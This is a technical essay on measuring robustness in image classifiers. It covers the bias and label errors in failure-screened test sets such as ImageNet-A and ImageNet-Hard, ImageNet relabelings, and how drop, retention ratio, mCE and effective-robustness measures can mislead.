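MobileNetV3-Small, a network for phones, scores 16 times as high as ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, although ResNet-50 is about eight points better on clean images. The higher score doesn't show that MobileNetV3-Small is more robust, because when both networks can try 324 crops of each image, ResNet-50 leads on ImageNet-A by nearly nine points, about the same as its lead on clean images.

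The handicap seems to belong partly to particular trained weights. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, it scored 2.17%, still slightly below the 2.95% of an older VGG network. Taesiri and colleagues compared two sets of ResNet-50 weights from the same software library, one with an old training recipe and one with a newer recipe. They scored 0.21% and 16.62%. (Cropping also has a large effect on ImageNet-A scores.)

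This weakens the conclusion by Hendrycks and colleagues that better architectures were a more promising route to robustness than augmentation. They tried several kinds of augmentation on ResNet-50, and the best reached only 7.3%. Replacing the network's building blocks with a newer design, Res2Net, gave 14.59%. But changing the architecture also makes a network less like the one used to screen the images. And an unmodified ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe later scored higher than Res2Net.

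### ImageNet-Hard and its own victim

Taesiri and colleagues screened images with CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. They made 324 crops of each image from ImageNet and six related test sets, and kept an image only if CLIP misclassified every crop. This left 13,925 images.

They knew that many of the labels were debatable and tried to clean them up. They first removed 295 unusable images, some of them entirely black. One author then flagged 3,133 of the rest as ambiguous, and after students reviewed these, the team discarded 2,280. They also dropped 370 images from near-duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980. They estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still noisy.

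On this set, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 1.86%, below even AlexNet's 7.34%. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scores 2.02%, and all 68 models that the team tested from OpenCLIP, a collection of similar networks, score below 16%. An ordinary ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet scores 18.52%.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard rank the same two networks in opposite orders. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 71.28% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scores 0.21%, but on ImageNet-Hard ResNet-50 scores 14.74% and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 1.86%. On each test set, the lower-scoring network is the model, or the kind of model, that the makers used to screen the images.

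### Two relabelings of ImageNet

Measuring how many wrong labels a screen collects requires a set of images with reliable labels. Earlier relabeling projects often covered only part of ImageNet's validation set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists one that covered 20% of it and another that covered 40%. Two other projects went through all 50,000 images.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced "reassessed labels" (ReaL). Human raters accepted or rejected classes that a group of models had proposed for each image. The new labels removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, but raters could not accept a class that no model had proposed.

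Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the images from scratch. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. They could consult suggestions from models but did not have to follow them. Their labels, called ReImageNet, indicate that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. For example, a photograph of a suspension bridge was originally labeled "pier". A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none from the 1,000 classes.

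The two relabelings often disagree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that they agreed for 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. It also found that 11.1% of the labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. Guo therefore computed the main results with both.

### Stricter screens collect more wrong labels

Guo used 103 public classifiers to select validation images that models got wrong, in hundreds of different ways, and counted how many of the selected images had a wrong label. A single ResNet-50 failed on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those were mislabelled. A group of 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels all failed on 1,892 images. Among those with a clear ReImageNet verdict, 61% were mislabelled (69% under ReaL).

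Another 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a network may have named a different one. Only 11% are what a benchmark builder would hope for, correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which none of the 66 networks gave a valid answer.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, $f$ the share of images that survive, and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

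$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

The 66-classifier screen kept about 21% of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A good network is unlikely to give a wrong answer just because the label is wrong, so its correct answer is counted as a failure. Ranking images by the networks' average confidence in the label, a method for finding label errors, produced a set of the same size in which 58% of the labels were wrong. A strict failure screen therefore finds label errors about as well as a method designed to find them, but the benchmark builder keeps those errors in the test set.

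Guo found that $\theta$ depends mainly on how many images survive, and fitted the curve

$$\hat\theta=\pi\,e^{a}f^{\,\beta-1},\qquad a=0.259,\ \beta=0.528 .$$

Each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of $2^{0.472}\approx1.39$. If 10.8% of the images survive, the curve gives 41% wrong labels. Under ReaL the growth factor is smaller, 1.24. The growth is about the same whether a builder tightens the screen by adding more networks or by giving each network more random views of the image. It is slower with zooming, because networks often match some crop of even a mislabelled image to its label, perhaps because the crop frames an object similar to the one in the label.

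A version with separate constants for each way of tightening the screen also worked for networks that Guo had not used in the fit. Its average error was 2.4 percentage points both for screens made from 22 image-text models and for screens made from 14 models with very large pretraining sets. These tests still used the same ImageNet images. Guo also applied the rules behind three published test sets to the validation images. One of these sets, ImageNet-D, consists of computer-generated pictures that four models misclassified.

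| Rule, applied to ImageNet's validation images | Survivors | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard: CLIP fails on 324 crops | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A: ResNet-50 fails on ten crops, with 200 possible answers | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |

The prediction for ImageNet-A is far too high because of output masking, which rules out the other 800 classes. Masking removes correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures from the test set at about the same rate, so the set shrinks but the share of wrong labels hardly changes. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes as answers, 6.9% of the images remained, 28% of those had wrong labels, and the prediction was off by only four points.

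On new images, the curve errs in the other direction and predicts too few wrong labels. Of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 networks missed, 67% were mislabelled, while the curve predicted 46%. It also underestimated the share of wrong labels among images that passed strict screens on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The best networks there almost never miss a correctly labelled picture, so wrong labels make up a large part of their misses. Anyone building a test set from new photographs should check a sample of the images that pass the screen rather than rely on the curve alone.

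### Label errors in the published sets

These percentages come from screening the validation images. The makers of the published sets used other images as well and removed many bad ones by hand, so Guo also audited two of the sets directly.

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so ReImageNet's labels apply to it. Of 5,464 such images with a clear verdict, 32% have no correct label among those ImageNet-Hard accepts. For the other half, one volunteer judged 200 images without seeing any model's output. Of the 143 they could decide, 41% had a wrong label. ObjectNet images had the highest error rate, at 66%, although some of these may show objects that nobody could recognise. Overall, at least a third of ImageNet-Hard appears to be mislabelled, more than twice its makers' estimate.

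ImageNet-A is much cleaner. The same volunteer found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 images they could judge, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. That is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, so Guo reports no measurable excess of wrong labels. One likely reason is that graduate students who had memorised the classes made the final selection, choosing 80 dragonfly images from 1,452, for example. The evidence is thin, though, because the volunteer marked another 60 images as unclear and missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a separate check.

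Volkov and colleagues came to a less favourable view of ImageNet-A. They looked at images for which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agreed on an answer. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, it contradicted the label for 14.80% of 3,541 images. They attribute the difference to wrong labels:

$$(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3541\approx 433 .$$

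This is 5.8% of ImageNet-A, and they call it a lower bound. It is a lower bound only if the two models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary pictures, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because networks fail on them. Still, Guo's sample is too small to rule out that wrong labels are somewhat more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. The volunteer's interval includes both ImageNet's error rate for these 200 classes, 6.5%, and a rate twice as high.

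### How corrections affect scores and rankings

Correcting the labels of ImageNet-Hard can change a score a lot or hardly at all, depending on the scoring rules. On the half from ImageNet, the best of Guo's 103 models scores 62.5% with the original labels. If ReImageNet's classes also count as correct, it scores 70.5%, but this still gives credit for matching original labels that are wrong. Guo also tried accepting only classes that are in the picture and leaving out pictures with no ImageNet class. On the remaining pictures, the same model scored 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% with the corrected ones. A quarter of its former errors now counted as correct, but 13% of its former successes now counted as errors because the original label named something that was not in the picture.

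Correcting the labels changes the rankings less than it changes the scores under the generous rule. Guo compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly $1-2d$, where $d$ is the share of pairs of models that swap places. Over the whole benchmark, the best model gained 13.3 points with the generous rule, but $\tau$ was 0.90, so only about 5% of pairs swapped. With the strict rule on the ImageNet half, $\tau$ was 0.93 and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. A wrong label usually lowers every good model's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect their order. Two models swap only if their scores were close and the lower one gains more from the corrections.

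Differences between whole families of models can be more fragile. Guo calculated the effective robustness of 22 image-text models, which classify by matching pictures to class names, without training on ImageNet labels. Effective robustness here is a model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard minus the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy. The models averaged −3.7 points with the original answers and +2.1 with the generous corrections, so the family went from less robust than expected to more robust than expected.

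| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Source of corrections | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from ImageNet | Human annotators | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Other images | Two AI models | +6.5 | +14.7 |
| Whole benchmark | Both | −3.7 | +2.1 |

The corrections helped image-text models on both halves, but neither half's average changed sign. On the half with human corrections, the models started 12.5 points below expectation, so a gain of about four points still left them below it. The overall average started close to zero because it combines a large negative number with a positive one, so a moderate shift was enough to change its sign.

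The evidence for the larger gain is also weaker. The corrections for the other images came from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose from lists of classes that an image-text model helped propose. Leaving out the three models that made the proposals barely changes the result (−3.9 to +1.9), but the remaining image-text models may favor the same classes. Guo suggests, but has not tested, that wrong labels hurt image-text models the most because CLIP did the screening. The negative score on the ImageNet half could have the same cause, so it is poor evidence that image-text models lack robustness.

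### Whether to use failure-screened sets

The best argument for these test sets is that they show larger differences in accuracy between strong networks. EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Base are about six percentage points apart on clean images and 27 points apart on ImageNet-A. Many pictures in an ordinary test set are so easy that nearly every network gets them right, often with help from a familiar background, so they don't help show which network is better. The failures are also not limited to ResNet-50, since DenseNet-121, a different CNN, also scored about 2% on ImageNet-A.

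That advantage fades over time. The best of Guo's models scored 91.5% on a sample of ImageNet-A. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, there is little room left to improve, and a higher score may only mean that a network's output matches more of the wrong labels.

The handicap is the more serious problem when comparing architectures. ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A and CLIP's on ImageNet-Hard are not valid measures of robustness. Comparisons between other networks are safer, but they can still be biased. Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-Base by 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, but ConvNeXt is a CNN like the ResNet-50 used to screen the images, so it may share more of that model's mistakes than Swin does. Even a slight handicap would be enough to produce that lead.

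Test-set builders can reduce the label problem by checking the labels of the images they select. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 networks got wrong and kept only the 444 that both relabelings confirm as correctly labelled pictures of a single object. The average accuracy of 36 other networks was 22% before this check and 44% after it, compared with 79% on all validation images, so the confirmed images are still hard. The check also changed some networks' rankings by as many as eight places. It does not remove the disadvantage of the networks used to select the images, so Guo scored only networks that were not used for selection.

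## Dividing shifted accuracy by clean accuracy

For any network and test set, there are two scores to compare: clean accuracy $C$ and shifted accuracy $S$. Researchers combine them in several ways to express what the shift costs. With both scores written as fractions, the simplest measures are the accuracy drop $D$, the retention ratio $R$ and the error ratio $Q$:

$$D=C-S,\qquad R=\frac{S}{C},\qquad Q=\frac{1-S}{1-C}.$$

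A network whose accuracy falls from 80% on clean data to 60% on shifted data has lost 20 points, kept 75% of its accuracy and doubled its errors. A robust network has a small drop, a high retention ratio and a low error ratio.

The three measures can lead to different conclusions about the same networks. The table shows all three for four CNNs that Recht and colleagues tested on the MatchedFrequency version of ImageNetV2. An automated search produced PNASNet's design, and the VGG-19 here includes batch normalisation, a later addition that makes training more stable.

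| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) | Retention ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.871 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.856 | 1.52 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.834 | 1.48 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.779 | 1.29 |

By the drop and the retention ratio, PNASNet is the most robust of the four and AlexNet the least. The error ratio reverses the order. PNASNet makes so few errors on the original images that a 10.7-point drop in accuracy increases its errors by 63%, while AlexNet's 12.5-point drop increases its errors by only 29%.

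The drop can also make a poor classifier look better than it is. Recht and colleagues tested one based on Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks became standard. Its accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, a drop of 11.0 points, which is slightly less than ResNet-152's. Its error ratio of 1.17 is better than that of any network in the table. Only the retention ratio, 0.687, ranks it last.

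### Why the retention ratio rises with clean accuracy

Hesse and colleagues divide by clean accuracy to make their robustness scores depend less on it. The division removes the dependence completely only if shifted accuracy is proportional to clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2 it isn't: the networks lie close to a straight line, $S=aC+b$, that misses the origin. Dividing by $C$ gives

$$R=a+\frac{b}{C},\qquad \frac{dR}{dC}=-\frac{b}{C^2}.$$

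If $b$ is negative, the ratio rises with clean accuracy, even among networks that all lie exactly on the line. On ImageNetV2, $a$ is 1.11 and $b$ is −0.202, so the formula predicts a ratio of 0.866 at PNASNet's clean accuracy and 0.752 at AlexNet's. The predicted difference is 0.114, and the measured difference is 0.092. Clean accuracy therefore accounts for all of PNASNet's lead, and AlexNet does slightly better than the line predicts.

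This doesn't require a slope above 1. Suppose every network lost 12 points, so that $a=1$ and $b=-0.12$. A network with 84% clean accuracy would keep 85.7% of it, and one with 60% would keep 80%. The first would look more robust by the ratio, although both lost the same number of points.

The other two measures have the same kind of problem. On the same line,

$$D=(1-a)\,C-b,\qquad Q=a+\frac{1-a-b}{1-C}.$$

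Each measure is independent of clean accuracy only for networks on a particular kind of line, so anyone who uses it is assuming that equally robust networks lie on such a line.

| Measure | Equally robust networks are assumed to | Condition on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | lose the same number of points | $a=1$ |
| Retention ratio | keep the same share of their correct answers | $b=0$ |
| Error ratio | multiply their errors by the same factor | $a+b=1$ |

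The ImageNetV2 line meets none of these conditions. Its $1-a-b$ is 0.092, so the error ratio gets worse as clean accuracy approaches 100%, and PNASNet ranks last as a result. Effective robustness fits the line to data, so it doesn't have to assume one of these conditions in advance.

### mCE and the choice of reference

For ImageNet-C, the usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let $E^f_{c,s}$ be the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Then

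$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

The mCE formula divides a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. This divisor is the same for every network tested, so the division does not adjust for a network's own clean accuracy. A network with higher clean accuracy therefore tends to have a lower mCE, just as it tends to have higher shifted accuracy.

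The mCE divides a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. This puts the corruption types on a more comparable scale before averaging. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE an ordinary average of the errors.

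Any baseline gives a usable scale, but changing it also changes how much each corruption counts. An error on corruption $c$ is weighted by one divided by the baseline's error on $c$, so the corruptions on which the baseline has the lowest error count the most. ResNet-50's error is 57% of AlexNet's on brightness and 89% on glass blur, so switching the baseline from AlexNet to ResNet-50 would make brightness count 56% more relative to glass blur.

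That can be enough to reverse a ranking, as in an example with two invented networks and two corruptions. The old reference has errors of 40% on brightness and 80% on glass blur, and the new reference has errors of 20% and 70%.

| Network | Brightness error | Glass blur error | mCE, old reference | mCE, new reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20% | 66% | 66.3 | 97.1 |
| G | 24% | 56% | 65.0 | 100.0 |

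Switching from the old reference to the new one moves F ahead of G. Real networks often differ more uniformly. Hendrycks and Dietterich published corruption errors for seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Dividing these errors by ResNet-50's instead of AlexNet's raises ResNet-18's score from 84.7 to 110.3 and VGG-19's (with batch normalisation) from 81.6 to 106.1, but all seven networks stay in the same order.

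*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies the mCE to vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions about pictures. The reference for each of its two question sets is the model with the lowest clean accuracy on that set. This is Gemma-3-12B (85.3%) on MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and Molmo2-8B (31.2%) on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects.

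Molmo2-8B has an mCE of 78.2 on MMBench and 100 on MMMU-Pro, where it is the reference. These numbers can't be compared to tell whether it handles corruption better on one set, because they have different divisors. The weakest model on clean images also may not be the weakest on corrupted ones. Gemma-3-12B has an mCE of 101.1 on MMMU-Pro, slightly worse than the reference. If someone adds a weaker model and applies the same rule, every published score changes. A fixed reference such as AlexNet avoids this, even if it is outdated.

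### Relative mCE and the size of the loss

Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a version that measures degradation. It subtracts each network's clean error $E_{\text{clean}}$ before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_s\big(E^f_{c,s}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_s\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

Averaging over the 15 corruption types gives the relative mCE. Each bracket is an accuracy drop, so the relative mCE compares a network's drops with AlexNet's. Many later networks had a worse relative mCE than AlexNet, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

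Results from Hesse and colleagues show how much this conclusion depends on the measure. On ImageNet-C, they report an average retention ratio (shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy) of 0.34 for AlexNet and 0.51 for ResNet-50. Multiplying each ratio by the model's clean accuracy gives its average shifted accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retention ratio |
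|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57 | 19 | 38 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 39 | 37 | 0.51 |

The drops are almost the same, but ResNet-50 classifies twice as many corrupted images correctly as AlexNet and keeps half of its accuracy, while AlexNet keeps a third. Comparing drops also penalises accurate networks when corruption is severe. AlexNet's clean accuracy is 57%, so it can't lose more than 57 points. If a corruption made images unrecognisable to both networks, ResNet-50 would lose about 76 points, a third more than AlexNet, even though both would end up with the same accuracy.

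A fairer way to express a loss may be as a share of what a network could lose. The retention ratio does this on the assumption that a network could lose all of its accuracy. For vision-language models that is often false, since they can answer some questions from the text alone. Saxena and colleagues therefore measure accuracy $N$ without the image and calculate

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{C-S}{C-N}.$$

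With $N=0$ this is $1-R$. For classifiers with 1,000 balanced classes, $N$ would be about 0.1%, too little to matter. $N$ matters a great deal on MMMU-Pro, because removing the image lowers the models' accuracy by only 7 to 17 points. InternVL3.5-8B has the third-best mCE of nine models there, but the second-worst RCE. Its answers are relatively accurate on corrupted images, but corruption removes 16.5% of the accuracy it gains from having an image.

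A small denominator also makes the measure unstable. Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, and its average RCE is −6.8%, so it did slightly better with corrupted images than with clean ones. The test used 532 questions, so for this model a single answer changes the RCE in any one setting by 2.6 percentage points.

### A higher ratio with lower accuracy

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it. It makes networks much more resistant to adversarial attacks but usually lowers their clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with standard versions of the same or similar architectures and reported that adversarial training also improves robustness to images from other domains.

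They measured the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy on five test sets: ImageNet-R, sketches, restyled photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes. A network's score is the geometric mean of these five retention ratios. Clean accuracy is the denominator of all five, so multiplying the score by it gives the geometric mean of the five shifted accuracies.

The adversarially trained networks have a higher average ratio than the standard networks, 0.63 against 0.60, but a lower average clean accuracy, 74% against 82%. Multiplying the averages gives a shifted accuracy of about 47% for the adversarially trained group and 49% for the standard group. To match the standard group's shifted accuracy, the adversarially trained group would have needed a ratio of $0.60\times0.82/0.74$, or about 0.66.

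Multiplying two averages only approximates the average of the products. The results for the individual networks allow a more exact comparison. Each cell below gives the standard network first and the adversarially trained one second. (a) and (b) mark networks from two different teams.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | Retention ratio | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 → 64 | 0.50 → 0.41 | 38 → 26 |
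| Wide ResNet-50 | 78 → 68 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 37 → 32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81 → 77 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 45 → 39 |
| DeiT-S / ViT-S | 80 → 73 | 0.59 → 0.72 | 47 → 53 |
| Swin-B | 84 → 77 | 0.60 → 0.74 | 50 → 57 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 83 → 73 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 50 → 45 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 84 → 74 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 55 → 56 |
| ConvNeXt-B (a) | 84 → 77 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 55 → 48 |
| ConvNeXt-B (b) | 84 → 76 | 0.66 → 0.80 | 55 → 61 |
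| ConvNeXt-L (a) | 84 → 78 | 0.67 → 0.86 | 56 → 67 |
| ConvNeXt-L (b) | 84 → 77 | 0.67 → 0.49 | 56 → 38 |

The last column averages 50% for the standard networks and 47% for the adversarially trained ones, so the reversal between the groups still appears. Among the individual pairs, only ConvNeXt-T shows it, with a higher ratio and a lower shifted accuracy after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network is ahead on both measures in five pairs and behind on both in four. The Wide ResNets tie on the ratio.

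The group averages reverse because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in every pair, by 4 to 12 points. Converting the ratios into shifted accuracy therefore shrinks each gain and enlarges each loss.

Neither average is very informative about adversarial training in general. The two adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, but one has a ratio of 0.86 and the other 0.49. The difference of 0.03 between the groups is much smaller than that gap, and it was not significant even at the loosest threshold Hesse and colleagues used ($p<0.2$). The difference in clean accuracy was significant at their strictest threshold ($p<0.05$).

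Another of their comparisons shows the same reversal between group averages. Networks that had self-supervised pretraining, and in which only the final layer learned from ImageNet's labels, have an average ratio of 0.59, against 0.58 for ordinary networks. But their clean accuracy is 75% against 81%, so their shifted accuracy is roughly 44% against 47%.

### Ratios above 1

A retention ratio above 1 suggests that a network does better under the shift than without it. Hesse and colleagues report such ratios for many vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP models. The table also includes two CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Shifted accuracy is again the product of the other two columns.

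| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Retention ratio | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63 | 1.12 | 71 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68 | 1.11 | 75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76 | 1.04 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 82 | 0.80 | 66 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 85 | 0.82 | 70 |

Low clean accuracy is one reason for the high ratios. The first three models classify "zero-shot", by matching images to class names, which puts them at a disadvantage on ImageNet because many of its classes are hard to tell apart by name alone. Fine-tuning removes much of this disadvantage. It raised the clean accuracy of ViT-B/32 by 19 points and lowered its shifted accuracy by 5, so its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.80. On a logarithmic scale, almost four-fifths of that fall comes from the higher clean accuracy and the rest from the lower shifted accuracy.

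The classes are another reason. The clean accuracy in the denominator covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but ImageNet-R has only 200, and the other four sets, in the versions that Hesse and colleagues used, have 16 broad categories. With $C_K$ and $S_K$ again as clean and shifted accuracy on the test set's own classes, the reported ratio is

$$\frac{S_K}{C}=\frac{S_K}{C_K}\times\frac{C_K}{C}.$$

Only the first factor on the right measures retention. The second reflects the advantage of an easier set of classes, and it can push the ratio above 1 by itself. For the huge ViT tested on LAION-C, the second factor is 99.8/88.6, so the ratio would be 1.13 even with no shift.

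This factor probably favours weaker models, which gain more when the choices become easier. That may be why the ratio falls from CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 even though shifted accuracy rises from 71% to 79%. The straight line for the three zero-shot models has a positive $b$, so their ratio falls as clean accuracy rises, the reverse of what happens on ImageNetV2. Choosing among them by retention ratio would mean picking the model that is least accurate on both clean and shifted images.

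Vision-language models lead on these test sets even when shifted accuracy isn't divided by clean accuracy, taking 14 of the top 15 places among the 326 models. The best vision-language model reaches 87%, and the best other model reaches 79%. The vision-language models' training data probably included many drawings and other renditions, so their lead is weak evidence about architecture.

### When each number is useful

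People who use a classifier experience its absolute accuracy. If a share $p$ of their images is shifted and the rest are ordinary, the accuracy they get is

$$A(p)=(1-p)\,C+p\,S=C-pD .$$

Of the two Swin-B networks above, the standard one has a clean accuracy of 84% and loses about 34 points under shift, while the adversarially trained one has a clean accuracy of 77% and loses about 20. Their overall accuracy is equal when roughly half of the images are shifted. When fewer are shifted, the standard network gives more correct answers overall, despite its lower retention ratio and lower shifted accuracy. The drop therefore matters to users too, because it determines how quickly overall accuracy falls as shifted images become more common.

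Normalising is useful for researchers who want to know why a network does well under shift. Since $S=RC$, the ratio separates the two sources of shifted accuracy and can indicate where there is more to gain. ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76% and a ratio of 0.51 on ImageNet-C. Raising the ratio to 0.60 would add about 7 points of shifted accuracy, while raising clean accuracy to 80% at the same ratio would add only 2.

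A ratio is of little use without its two components, because a value of 0.60 could describe a network whose accuracy falls from 84% to 50% or one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 36%. Reporting $C$ and $S$ on the same classes lets readers calculate the drop, either ratio, or the accuracy for their own mix of clean and shifted images.

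## Measuring robustness against a fitted line

The drop, the retention ratio and the error ratio each depend on an assumption about how shifted accuracy should rise with clean accuracy. Another option is to measure both accuracies on many networks, fit a line, and see how far a particular network lies above or below it. Taori and colleagues introduced this method in 2020.

### Effective and relative robustness

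The method starts with a set of baseline networks that nobody designed to be robust. Each network becomes a point on a graph, with its clean accuracy $C$ on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy $S$ on the vertical axis. A line through the points gives a predicted shifted accuracy $\beta(C)$ for any clean accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its distance above the line,

$$\rho=S-\beta(C).$$

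Of the two invented networks from the start, A has 76% clean accuracy and 50% shifted accuracy, and B has 84% and 56%. B gains six points of shifted accuracy for its eight extra points of clean accuracy. It therefore has higher effective robustness only if baseline networks gain less than 0.75 points of shifted accuracy per point of clean accuracy, which can't be determined from these four accuracies.

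A change to a network can raise $\rho$ by lowering clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, $S'-S$, where $S$ is the shifted accuracy of the original network and $S'$ that of the modified one. A useful change should raise both $\rho$ and relative robustness, but adversarial training often does not. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where a network must classify a video frame and its near-identical neighbours correctly, adversarially trained networks have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 are on average 8.5 points less accurate on this dataset than the original.

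Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe an even simpler way to get above the line, which is to guess at random on some images. PNASNet has a clean accuracy of 82.9% and scores 72.2% on ImageNetV2. If it guessed on 32% of the images, its scores would fall to 56.5% and 49.2%. AlexNet has the same clean accuracy of 56.5% but scores only 44.0% on ImageNetV2, so the guessing PNASNet would look about five points more robust than AlexNet. Its relative robustness compared with the normal PNASNet would be −23 points.

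### Results on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 standard networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$) and well on ObjectNet ($r^2=0.95$). Changing the architecture changed both accuracies but rarely moved a network off the line.

Most networks with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, also stayed close to the line on these two sets. The best results came from networks with much more training data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it. But more data didn't always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second,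 lowered both accuracies but left effective robustness unchanged.

Interventions did better on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and sculptures. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above the line. An adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers was 22.7 points above it and scored 5.7 points higher than the original network. One network trained on more data was 29.1 points above the line, though its training images may have included such renditions. The finding that few interventions beat the line therefore applies mainly to ordinary photographs.

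Later work found that networks trained on captioned images lie far above the ImageNet line, which started a dispute about whether they are more robust or the line is wrong for them. Other researchers found datasets with no such line, or with one that slopes downwards.

### Residuals for four networks

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 is, in per cent,

$$\beta(C)=1.11\,C-20.2 .$$

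For PNASNet, the fitted line predicts $1.11\times82.9-20.2=71.8$, and the measured accuracy is 72.2, so the residual is +0.4. The table repeats the calculation for the four CNNs whose retention ratios appeared earlier and shows the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues report for them. They fitted their line after applying the logit transformation, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, to both accuracies, so it appears as a curve when the accuracies are plotted untransformed.

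| Network | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) | Residual, straight line | Effective robustness, logit line | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 71.8 | 72.2 | +0.4 | +0.21 | 0.871 |
| ResNet-152 | 66.7 | 67.0 | +0.3 | +0.27 | 0.856 |
| VGG-19 | 62.2 | 61.9 | −0.3 | +0.18 | 0.834 |
| AlexNet | 42.5 | 44.0 | +1.5 | −0.28 | 0.779 |

AlexNet is clearly the least robust of the four models by the retention ratio, but the most robust when measured against the straight line, while the other three keep their order. Against the logit line, AlexNet is last again, and ResNet-152 is narrowly ahead of PNASNet.

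Most of these differences are too small to matter. With 10,000 test images, each measured accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±1 point, and rounding the slope to 1.11 can move PNASNet's residual by 0.4 points. AlexNet's +1.5 is the only residual larger than one point, and it disappears with the logit line. All four networks are probably about equally robust on ImageNetV2, even though their retention ratios differ widely.

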